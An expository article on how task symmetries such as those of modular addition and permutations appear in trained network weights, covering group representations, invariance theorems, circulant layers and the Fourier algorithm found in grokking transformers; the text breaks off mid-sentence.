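# How the symmetries of a task show up in the weights of a trained neural network

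## What a task symmetry is and where a network could carry it

A task symmetry is a transformation of a task's inputs that leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it in a fixed, known way. Adding hours on a clock has both kinds. Swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged, since five hours after nine o'clock and nine hours after five o'clock are both two o'clock. Raising the first number by one, from nine to ten, raises the answer by one, from two to three. We can write clock addition as f(a, b) = (a + b) mod 12, where "mod 12" means the remainder after division by 12. The two symmetries above are then f(b, a) = f(a, b) and f(a + s, b) = (f(a, b) + s) mod 12.

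A neural network can learn this task from examples alone. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them little by little until the outputs match the examples. Nobody programs the swap or the shift into the network. Yet when Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they found that it placed the input numbers on circles. An imprint of a symmetry is structure in the weights that results from that symmetry in the task or the data, and not from the network's design.

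### Groups, invariance and orbits

Mathematicians describe symmetries with groups. A group is a set of transformations in which any two combine into another member of the set, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Combining three in a row must also give the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. The three rotations that carry an equilateral triangle onto itself, by 0, 120 and 240 degrees, form a group. Two turns of 120 degrees make one of 240, and a third returns the triangle to its starting position, so the rotations combine the way hours add on a three-hour clock.

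The six permutations of three objects also form a group, but unlike the triangle's rotations, they are not commutative, meaning that the order of combining them can matter. Swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. The group still contains a copy of the rotation group, because "no change" and the two cyclic shifts (ABC to BCA, ABC to CAB) combine exactly as the rotations do. These three permutations are a subgroup, and the remaining three, the swaps, are a coset of that subgroup, which is a shifted copy of the same size.

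If the corners of the triangle hold the numbers 5, 2 and 9, turning the triangle leaves the largest number at 9 but moves it to a different corner. The function that returns the largest number is invariant, meaning that f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g and input x. The function that returns its position is equivariant, meaning that f(g·x) = g·f(x), so the output changes in a way that matches the input. Clock addition is invariant under swapping its two inputs and equivariant under shifting one of them.

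The orbit of an object is everything that the group can turn it into. The orbit of ABC under the six permutations has six rows, but the orbit of AAB has only three (AAB, ABA and BAA), because some permutations leave it unchanged. In the clock task, moving one hand forward an hour and the other back an hour preserves the sum, so (9, 5), (10, 4) and (11, 3) all lie in one orbit. The 144 possible pairs fall into twelve orbits of twelve pairs, one for each answer, so adding correctly amounts to identifying the orbit.

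### Representations and characters

Networks compute by multiplying and adding numbers, so a group is most useful here when expressed in numbers. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every group element g so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). For the triangle's rotations, the natural choice is the 2 × 2 matrix that turns the plane by an angle θ, with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses the same matrices for a polygon with n corners, whose kth rotation turns the plane by 360k/n degrees. Multiplying every angle by the same whole number gives another representation, and that number is called its frequency. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour moves the hand by 30 degrees at frequency 1, as on an ordinary dial, and by 150 degrees at frequency 5.

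The permutations of three objects also have a natural representation, the 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a vector (x, y, z). This one splits into two smaller representations. The first is the line of vectors with three equal coordinates, which no permutation changes. The second is the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero, which every permutation maps to itself. The six permutations act on this plane as the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. A representation that cannot be split this way is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. The line and the plane are both irreps, and the group has only one other, the sign, which multiplies by −1 for a swap and by +1 otherwise.

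The character of a representation is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries, as a function of the group element. For a rotation by θ it is 2 cos θ. The irreps of the six permutations have these characters:

| Irrep | Matrix size | No change | Each cyclic shift | Each swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Plane | 2 × 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

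A character is never larger than its value at the identity. In the bottom row, only the identity reaches that value, so this character is good for detecting that nothing has changed. The sign character also takes its largest value at other elements, so it cannot detect this on its own.

A function on a group is a list of numbers, one per element, and the group Fourier transform rewrites it as a sum of parts, one for each irrep. An irrep of size d × d accounts for d² of the numbers, so for the six permutations of three objects, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For clock addition, the parts are waves of single frequencies. With real numbers, a wave is a cosine and sine pair, which corresponds to a 2 × 2 rotation. With complex numbers, that rotation splits in two, and every irrep of a commutative group has size one. The transform matters for networks because *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues,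 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, an invariant network's weights must take the form of irreps.

### The networks

Most of the experiments use very small networks and tables of a binary operation, such as addition modulo a prime or the composition of permutations. The network trains on some of the table's entries and must fill in the rest. Each symbol enters as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the symbol's place and 0 everywhere else. All one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the input doesn't show that 3 is next to 4. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grokking* that a network can learn about the symbols only from how they interact in the equations.

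The first layer of weights replaces each one-hot vector by an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. A hidden layer of neurons follows. Each neuron adds up its inputs with its own weights and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The last weights convert the neurons' outputs into one score for every possible answer, and the highest score wins. In the simplest design the score of answer c, given inputs a and b, is

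score(c) = Σₘ uₘ(c) · σ(lₘ(a) + rₘ(b)),

where the sum runs over the neurons m, and l, r and u are tables of learned numbers for the left input, the right input and the output. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, study essentially this network with σ(x) = x². They need separate tables for left and right because in a non-commutative group "a then b" and "b then a" have different answers. Chughtai and colleagues keep the two embeddings separate for the same reason.

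The other standard design is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. Nanda and colleagues trained one that reads the three tokens a, b and "=", turns each into an embedding of 128 numbers and adds a learned vector for its position. Four attention heads then move information between the tokens. To score how strongly one token attends to another, a head multiplies the first token's embedding by its query-key matrix (the product of its query and key weights) and then by the second token's embedding. The head passes on an average of information from the tokens, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A hidden layer of 512 neurons follows, and then the output scores. The network gives its answer at the "=" token.

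Grokking happens when a network fits its training examples early but begins to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. Power and colleagues, who first reported it, trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. The transformer reached near-perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps, but reached comparable accuracy on the other half only after almost a million.

The delay comes from the training conditions. Nanda and colleagues saw it end after about 10,000 passes through the data, and found no grokking without regularization, which is some pressure towards simpler weights. One form is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. But the million-step run used no weight decay, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a quantitative account of grokking without it. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that the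 delay occurs even in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and that tuning the training settings can lengthen or remove it. Their setting involves no group, so late generalization alone does not show that a network has found a symmetry.

### Four things called symmetry

The word "symmetry" has several uses in this literature, and an observation about one of them is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

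| | What one transforms | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task symmetry | The input | The correct answer, up to a known change | 9 + 5 and 5 + 9 |
| Data symmetry | The items in the data | The statistics of the training data | Moving every month on by one |
| Architectural symmetry | The input | The network's output, up to a known change, whatever its weights | Adding both inputs' embeddings from one shared table |
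| Parameter symmetry | The weights | The network's function | Reordering hidden neurons |

Either the task or the training data can have a symmetry that the other does not fully share. Power and colleagues drew their training equations at random, so the training set may include 3 + 5 but not 5 + 3. The task is symmetric under this swap, but the data is only roughly symmetric. When the training set is the complete table, as in the work of He and colleagues, both symmetries are exact. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. This is a symmetry of the data, but a model trained on that text has to predict words, not add months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026)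 extends the idea to other groups, and also distinguishes networks trained on a group operation from networks trained on natural text whose statistics happen to be symmetric.

Architectural symmetry exists before training starts. If a network looks up both inputs in one shared table and adds the results, it gives the same output for 9 + 5 and 5 + 9 even with random weights, so this symmetry is not evidence of learning. Other architectures make a symmetry easier to learn without imposing it. Power and colleagues found that operations symmetric in their two inputs tend to need less data than closely related asymmetric ones, and suspected that the transformer was partly responsible, since it can become symmetric just by ignoring its position vectors.

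Parameter symmetry concerns the weights and not the inputs. Take a network with two hidden neurons,

N(a, b) = 3·σ(2a − b) + 5·σ(2b − a).

Listing the neurons in the other order changes the list of weights from (2, −1, 3; −1, 2, 5) to (−1, 2, 5; 2, −1, 3) but does not change N. This holds for any task, whether or not the network has learned it. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey many more examples. With a ReLU, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's output. In an attention head, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key weights, so only their product, the query-key matrix, has a fixed meaning. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, call these transformations of the weights "architectural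 symmetries". They also warn that a task's invariance need not be a symmetry of any particular model's predictions, since a network can fail to learn it.

### Symmetric behaviour without symmetric weights

The network N above is not symmetric in its inputs: with σ as the ReLU, N(3, 1) = 15 and N(1, 3) = 25. If the coefficients 3 and 5 are both replaced by 1, both results become 5, and the network is invariant under the swap for every a and b. Neither neuron is symmetric on its own, since each weights one input by 2 and the other by −1. Swapping the inputs exchanges the two neurons, which leaves their sum unchanged. The task symmetry therefore appears in the hidden layer as a parameter symmetry, the exchange of two neurons.

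Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that this happens quite generally. If a network is invariant under a transformation g, then applying g to the input has the same effect as changing the first layer's weights, so the original and changed weights compute the same function. Suppose also that the weights are identifiable, meaning that two sets of weights compute the same function only if a parameter symmetry connects them. Then g must act on the hidden neurons as such a symmetry, for instance by permuting them. The same argument applies to equivariant functions and to every layer, apart from idle or duplicate neurons. The main weakness of the result is its reliance on identifiability, which mathematicians have proved for networks with the smooth function tanh but which is largely open for deep ReLU networks. The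 theorem also does not cover the skip connections of ordinary transformers.

Shahverdi and colleagues also trained small networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and in the second half of training penalised them for responding differently to an image and its mirror image. In the tanh networks, some first-layer filters were mirror-symmetric, and others were paired with their mirror images, sometimes with the sign reversed. In the tanh network trained to reproduce its input, a linear map predicted the first layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original with a median error of about 3 per cent, against 15 per cent for upside-down inputs. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the left-right error was 40 per cent after the first layer of weights and fell to 11 per cent only after the second. GELU satisfies σ(x) − σ(−x) = x, so pairs of neurons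 can pass a signal through unchanged, and the theorem's condition then fails. Because the penalty directly encouraged mirror symmetry, the experiment is evidence about where a network stores a symmetry, not about whether training finds one unaided.

Symmetry is hard to see in embeddings for a different reason, because it lies in the relations between points. Suppose the hours of a clock are evenly spaced on a circle that is tilted within a 128-dimensional space. The distance from 2 to 5 equals the distance from 7 to 10, and adding an hour is a rotation, but no single coordinate shows the circle.

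Given the symmetries of a task and its data, we can ask what structure a trained network's weights and embeddings contain, and where to look for it. When the task is unknown, we can ask what to infer from that structure. A circle of twelve points could come from clock addition, from the months in ordinary text, or from multiplication modulo 13. The numbers 1 to 12 are all powers of 2 modulo 13, and multiplying powers means adding exponents, so their multiplication table is the clock's addition table with the numbers relabeled. Power and colleagues note that a network with one-hot inputs cannot distinguish two such tasks.

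## Why an invariant network has constrained weights

If a network's output never changes under a group of transformations, its weights are constrained. The simplest case is a single neuron that outputs the squared magnitude of a weighted sum of its inputs. If shifting the inputs around a cycle never changes the output, the weights must form a wave of a single frequency.

### One neuron with three inputs

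Let the inputs be x₀, x₁ and x₂, the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂, and the output |w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂|². The inputs and weights may be complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. Multiplying the sum by a phase (a complex number of size 1) changes its angle but not its size, so the output stays the same.

A cyclic shift turns the input (x₀, x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₀, x₁), and the sum becomes w₀x₂ + w₁x₀ + w₂x₁. The original input gives the same sum if we replace the weights with (w₁, w₂, w₀). Shifting the input one way therefore has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. If the neuron is invariant, the original and shifted weights must give sums of equal size for every input.

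In particular, both sums must be zero for exactly the same inputs, which happens only when one weight vector is a multiple of the other. The shifted weights are then λ times the original ones, for some number λ. Shifting does not change a vector's length, so λ is a phase. Written out, this means

w₁ = λw₀, w₂ = λw₁, w₀ = λw₂.

Substituting each equation into the next gives w₀ = λ³w₀, so λ³ = 1. The three solutions are 1, the complex number ω with size 1 and an angle of 120 degrees, and its square ω², with an angle of 240 degrees. Apart from a common factor, the weights must be (1, 1, 1), (1, ω, ω²) or (1, ω², ω). These are the waves of frequency 0, 1 and 2, and also the three irreps of the three-hour clock. With n inputs, the same steps give λⁿ = 1 and n possible waves.

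The wave of frequency 1 gives an output of 7 for the input (1, 2, 4) and for its shifted versions (4, 1, 2) and (2, 4, 1). The weights (1, 1, 0), which are not a wave, give 9, 25 and 36 respectively for the same three inputs.

Ordinary networks have real weights, which give a single neuron of this kind much less freedom. The only real number whose cube is 1 is 1, so the neuron's three weights must all be equal. But two real neurons can together replace one complex neuron. One has the cosines of 0, 120 and 240 degrees as weights, (1, −½, −½), the other has the sines, (0, √3/2, −√3/2), and the network adds the squares of their weighted sums. For the input (1, 2, 4), the two neurons contribute 4 and 3, which add up to 7. For (4, 1, 2), they contribute 6.25 and 0.75, which also add up to 7.

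### The theorem for any finite group

Marchetti and colleagues proved a version of this result for every finite group. The input is a list with one number for each group element, and the group acts by moving the numbers around, as the cyclic shift does. A neuron has one weight W(g) for each element g. When the group is commutative, W(g) is a single complex number. Otherwise it may be a d × d matrix, because some irreps consist of matrices, and the neuron's weighted sum is then a matrix too. If the network is invariant and meets three further conditions, each neuron's weights have the form

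W(g) = A · ρ(g)⁻¹,

where ρ is an irrep and A is a fixed matrix. Once we know A and the irrep, we know every weight of the neuron. In the three-input example, A is the number w₀ and ρ(g)⁻¹ is λ raised to the power g.

One condition is the adjunction property, which means that transforming the input by g has the same effect on the output as transforming the weights by the inverse of g. The example used this property to replace a shift of the input with a shift of the weights. The property holds whenever a network uses its input only through weighted sums, and it turns a fact about inputs into a fact about weights.

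The network must also have what Marchetti and colleagues call unitary symmetries. If two settings of the weights compute the same function, and each neuron's weight vector has the same length in both, this condition requires each neuron's weights in one setting to equal its weights in the other times a unitary matrix. A unitary matrix preserves lengths, and a 1 × 1 unitary matrix is a phase. Shahverdi and colleagues rely on a looser form of identifiability that also lets neurons trade places, but the theorem here depends heavily on ruling that out.

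The last condition, surjectivity, requires the matrices W(g) of each neuron to span the space of all d × d matrices. When the weights are single numbers, this means only that they are not all zero. For larger matrices, the proof needs surjectivity because the earlier conditions supply a unitary matrix ρ(g) for every g but do not guarantee that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh). Transforming the weights by h and then by g must have the same effect as transforming them by gh, so ρ(g)ρ(h) and ρ(gh) act identically on every weight matrix. Since the weight matrices span the whole space, ρ(g)ρ(h) and ρ(gh) must be equal.

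Surjectivity also makes ρ irreducible. If all the matrices ρ(g) preserved some smaller subspace, every W(g) would send that subspace into a single smaller subspace, and the W(g) could not span all d × d matrices. On the three-hour clock, for example, this rules out a 2 × 2 neuron with the wave of frequency 1 in one diagonal entry and the wave of frequency 2 in the other, because its matrices are all diagonal and cannot span the 2 × 2 matrices. Since the space of d × d matrices has dimension d², the group must also have at least d² elements. For the six permutations of three objects, no neuron can be larger than 2 × 2.

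A corollary replaces surjectivity with the stronger condition that the weights of all the neurons together form a unitary matrix, up to a constant factor. Every irrep then appears exactly once, because two neurons with the same irrep cannot be orthogonal. The first layer therefore computes the full group Fourier transform, apart from one fixed matrix per neuron. For the three-hour clock, the network has three neurons, with frequencies 0, 1 and 2. For the six permutations, it has two neurons whose weights are single numbers and one whose weights are 2 × 2 matrices. Such weights are enough to reconstruct the group's multiplication table.

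Without the stronger condition, all the neurons could use the same frequency. Trained networks fall in between. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, networks trained on group multiplication use only some of the irreps. Which ones they use varies with the random starting point, and researchers still find out only after training. The theorem limits what each neuron can be, but does not predict which irreps will appear.

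### Which networks meet the conditions

The neuron with a squared output meets all the conditions, and so do the larger polynomial models, called spectral networks, that inspired the theorem. Other nonlinear functions σ also work for a single neuron, as long as no other point near zero gives the same output as zero. The output can then be used to find where the weighted sum is zero, which the three-input argument needed. Marchetti and colleagues' examples are the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, and the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. In both cases the neuron first takes the absolute value of its complex sum.

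The result is narrower for deep networks, covering only those with a first layer of complex weights and mutually orthogonal neurons, followed by layers that may be real. The function σ must be smooth and curved at zero. Near the first layer's output for a zero input, the later layers must also act as a weighted sum of the first-layer neurons, with distinct, nonzero coefficients. Marchetti and colleagues call this last requirement generic because almost every choice of coefficients satisfies it.

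A symmetric network can easily be one of the exceptions. Take three neurons that each read one input, with weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and add their squared outputs with equal coefficients. The result, |x₀|² + |x₁|² + |x₂|², is invariant under shifts, yet none of the weight vectors is a wave. For the input (1, 2, 4) it equals 21. Three neurons whose weights are the waves of frequency 0, 1 and 2 have squared outputs of 49, 7 and 7 for the same input, and a third of their sum is also 21. The two networks agree on every input, so the function alone doesn't determine which set of weights a network has. Changing the first network's coefficients to 1, 2 and 3 removes this ambiguity but also breaks the invariance, since the output is 57 for (1, 2, 4) and 30 for its shift (4, 1, 2).

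Complex weights are unusual in practice, which Marchetti and colleagues list as a limitation. They also leave open whether attention fits the framework, so the theorem does not apply directly to transformers. It also does not explain localised waves, such as the striped filters in image models that fade out away from a centre, because these are not irreps. The theorem extends to several separate copies of the group's elements, but its form is unsettled for inputs that some transformations leave in place, like the central pixel of a rotating picture.

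### Linear layers that commute with a group

Another argument avoids complex weights. It concerns an equivariant linear layer, meaning that a cyclic shift of the input shifts the output in the same way. If M is the layer's matrix and S is the matrix of the cyclic shift, then M and S commute (MS = SM).

The equation says that moving every row and every column of M one place along leaves M unchanged. The entry in row k and column l therefore equals the entry in row k + 1 and column l + 1, counting around the cycle, and each entry depends only on the difference k − l. For three inputs the rows of M are

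(a, c, b), (b, a, c), (c, b, a).

A matrix of this form is circulant. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) explains that a matrix is circulant exactly when it commutes with the shift. The layer has n free numbers instead of n².

A circulant matrix M rescales each wave without changing its frequency. Shifting a wave v multiplies it by a number λ, so Sv = λv, and λ is different for each frequency. Because M commutes with S, we have S(Mv) = M(Sv) = λ(Mv), so shifting Mv also multiplies it by λ. Only multiples of v have this property, so Mv is a multiple of v. The n scaling factors, one for each frequency, are the Fourier transform of the first column of M.

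Schur's lemma gives the corresponding result for other groups. A linear map that commutes with the group must be zero between two different irreps, and from a complex irrep to itself it can only multiply by a number. *Revisiting Multi-Permutation Equivariance through the Lens of Irreducible Representations* (2024) derives from this that if the input space contains irreps with multiplicities α₁, α₂ and so on, the layer has α₁² + α₂² + … free numbers. The cyclic shifts split the space of n inputs into n different waves, which gives n free numbers again.

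All permutations of the inputs together split the same space into just two irreps, the equal-entry vectors and the zero-sum vectors, as they did for three objects. That leaves two free numbers, and *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) writes the resulting layer as

T(x) = ax + b(x₁ + … + xₙ)(1, …, 1).

Each output is a times its own input plus b times the sum of all the inputs. With a = b = 1 and three inputs, the matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. It multiplies vectors whose entries are all equal by 4 and leaves vectors whose entries sum to zero unchanged.

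| The layer must commute with | Free numbers, 3 inputs | Free numbers, 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 144 |
| Cyclic shifts | 3 | 12 |
| All permutations | 2 | 2 |

With real numbers, an irrep may contribute two or four free numbers instead of one. For example, the three cyclic shifts rotate the plane of zero-sum vectors. Scalings and rotations of the plane both commute with these rotations, so the plane contributes two free numbers. The line of equal-entry vectors contributes one more, for a total of three, the same as in the circulant matrix.

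To apply this argument inside a network, we need to know how the group acts on the hidden neurons, which depends on the nonlinear function between the layers. The squared size of a complex number does not change when we multiply it by a phase, which is why a single neuron could be a wave. The ReLU allows far fewer transformations. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) lists the matrices that can be moved across a nonlinear function, and for the ReLU these only reorder neurons and multiply them by positive numbers. A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), is not one of them. Starting from (1, 1), turning and then applying the ReLU gives (0, 1), while the opposite order gives (−1, 1). Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, conclude that if every layer of a ReLU network is equivariant, the group must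 act on the hidden neurons by permuting and rescaling them.

### Invariance through copies

A network can also be invariant without any neuron being a wave. The swap-invariant network with the neurons σ(2a − b) and σ(2b − a) was of this kind, and the same construction works for cyclic shifts: choose any weight vector, give the network one neuron for each shifted version of it, and add up the outputs. The vector (1, −2, 0), for example, yields neurons with the weights

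(1, −2, 0), (0, 1, −2), (−2, 0, 1).

With the ReLU and the input (1, 2, 4), the neurons output 0, 0 and 2. For (4, 1, 2) they output 2, 0 and 0. The weights (1, −2, 0) mix frequency 0 with frequencies 1 and 2, so the Fourier transform of a single neuron has no special structure. The symmetry lies in the relation between the neurons, which form a full orbit of copies. Their three weight vectors are the rows of a circulant matrix, so the commuting argument still holds for the layer as a whole. That argument leaves three numbers free, which are the weights of one arbitrary neuron.

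For real ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this construction is essentially the only one. In *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022) put every such network into a standard form that merges duplicate neurons and gathers any purely linear part into a separate term. They proved that the network is invariant under a finite group of length-preserving transformations only if the group permutes the remaining neurons, up to sign, and all neurons in the same orbit have the same output weight. The deep-network version of the Fourier theorem excludes these equal coefficients.

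Under the six cyclic shifts of six inputs, an orbit has six, three, two or one neurons, depending on how many shifts it takes for the weight vector to repeat. Agrawal and Ostrowski found two more types, in which shifting eventually turns a weight vector into its negative. These types are possible because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so reversing the sign of a neuron's input changes the output only by a linear term, which the network's own linear term can absorb. For example, |x₀ − x₁| is invariant under swapping its inputs but needs only one ReLU neuron, because it equals 2·ReLU(x₀ − x₁) − (x₀ − x₁).

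The weights of that neuron, (1, −1), are the sign irrep of the swap. Under six cyclic shifts, the corresponding neuron has weights (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), which are the wave of frequency 3. A single ReLU neuron can therefore carry an irrep only if the irrep consists of the numbers 1 and −1. For all other frequencies, a ReLU network needs several neurons.

The classification also restricts the size of an invariant network. When the six transformations are rotations of the plane by multiples of 60 degrees, the orbits contain three or six neurons, and a linear term takes two more. A network with four, seven or ten hidden neurons can therefore be exactly invariant only if some of them are redundant. Agrawal and Ostrowski conjecture that the symmetry is harder to learn for networks of these sizes, but they do not test this.

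Two exceptions matter when looking for orbits in a trained network. First, the classification ignores idle neurons. Bökman and Kahl give the extreme case of a neuron that receives only the first of two inputs and has an output weight of zero. The network's output is constant and therefore invariant under swapping the inputs, even though its first layer treats them differently. Second, they point out that a network may be invariant on its data without being invariant on every input. If each image in a collection shows an important feature in several orientations, detecting it in one orientation is enough, and the network needs no copies of the detector.

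Task symmetries therefore typically produce two patterns in the weights, neurons that each carry a single irrep and orbits of copies of one neuron. A network can show both. For example, the weight vectors (1, −½, −½), (−½, 1, −½) and (−½, −½, 1) are shifted copies of each other, and each is also a real wave of frequency 1. The test for irreps is to take the group Fourier transform of each neuron's weights and check whether a single irrep dominates. The test for copies is to apply the group's transformations to each neuron's weights and search the layer for matches. The vectors derived from (1, −2, 0) pass only the second test. A single complex neuron with the weights (1, ω, ω²) passes only the first, because its shifted versions differ from it by a phase and add nothing new. Which pattern appears depends on the nonlinear function and on training as well as on invariance. He and colleagues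 proved that gradient descent leads to irreps in networks that learn group composition.

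## Modular addition: frequencies and circles in the weights

Addition modulo a prime is the most closely studied case of irreps in trained weights. The irreps here are single-frequency waves, and a network can use them to add by treating numbers as angles.

### Adding with angles

Let p be the modulus and let w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. We place the number a on a circle at the angle wa, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Since a full turn changes nothing, adding two angles gives the sum modulo p. But a network works with the coordinates, not the angles, and to get the coordinates of the sum it has to multiply:

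cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

In the last step, every candidate answer c receives the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This is a weighted sum of the two quantities above, with fixed weights cos(wc) and sin(wc), so an ordinary output layer can compute it. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

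For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206 degrees. These angles add up to 463 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 103 degrees, which is the angle of 2. In coordinates, 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The first formula gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2. The candidates then score as follows.

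| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its nearest rivals, 1 and 3. Frequencies 2 and 3 arrange the numbers around the circle in different orders, so the nearest rivals change, and the three frequencies together raise the lead to 3.5. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 are redundant because their cosines repeat those of 3, 2 and 1.

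A single frequency separates the correct answer from wrong ones much less clearly when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, the correct answer scores only about 0.0015 higher than the closest wrong answer. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is just short of one full turn of 113. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out.

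### A transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues discovered this algorithm by reverse-engineering their one-layer transformer. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay, for 40,000 passes through the data. They then took the Fourier transform of the embedding table across the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later layers used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are called the network's key frequencies.

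The same frequencies appear at the output. The matrix that maps the 512 hidden neurons to the 113 scores is almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder has a norm below 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. A weighted sum of the hidden neurons' activations determines how much each pattern contributes to the scores. Nanda and colleagues found that each of these ten sums was close to a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98 per cent of its variance. Five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95 per cent of the variance in the final scores.

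The multiplication happens in two places. When the "=" token attends to the two numbers, the share of attention going to the first is close to ½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), plus a similar sine term. If the head passes on cos(wa) from the first number and cos(wb) from the second, their weighted average is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²,

and the square contains the product cos(wa)cos(wb). Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have nearly opposite attention patterns, so their products cancel and they only enlarge the embeddings. That leaves the hidden layer to multiply at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

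Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any key frequency from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the hidden layer's inputs to the ten output patterns raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. These interventions are stronger evidence that the network uses the waves than the periodic weights alone, since a network could contain waves that play no part in its answers.

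### One neuron, one frequency

Individual neurons are simple too. In the same transformer, 433 of the 512 hidden neurons had more than 85 per cent of their variance explained by sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency. To see how such neurons can multiply without help from attention, suppose that a neuron squares its input and gives the number j the weight cos(wj + φ), whichever of the two inputs it is. The phase φ determines where the wave peaks. For the inputs a and b, the neuron squares cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and the square contains the product

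2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b)).

The first term on the right depends on the sum, but with an unwanted offset of 2φ. The output weights can remove it. If the neuron's weight for answer c is cos(wc + 2φ), multiplying that term by the weight gives

½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ).

The first part does not depend on the phase, so all neurons of this frequency contribute the same useful signal. The second part is positive for some phases and negative for others, and averages to zero if the phases are evenly spread.

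Trained networks have this arrangement. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table for addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input and output weights followed a wave of one frequency, with the output phase twice the input phase. All 11 frequencies appeared, the phases within each frequency were spread almost uniformly around the circle, and the waves had similar heights.

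The factor of two comes from using the same weights for both inputs. In their work on group composition, He and colleagues gave each input its own weights and trained 1,024 neurons on a 15-element group equivalent to addition modulo 15. Each neuron's two input phases were then independent, and its output phase equalled their sum. The neurons were spread about equally across all the nonzero frequencies.

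Although these calculations use squares, the ReLU networks work for the same reason. A ReLU is half of x + |x|. The x parts cancel when the phases are evenly spread, and |x|, like x², is the same for x and −x. He and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU in their trained network for addition modulo 23. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4 per cent, roughly the level of guessing, with x or x³. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that for an odd prime modulus, ReLU neurons with independent input phases and summed output phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer widens.

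Sharing the input weights has a cost. Squaring also produces terms that depend on only one input, and these do not all average out. What remains at each frequency is

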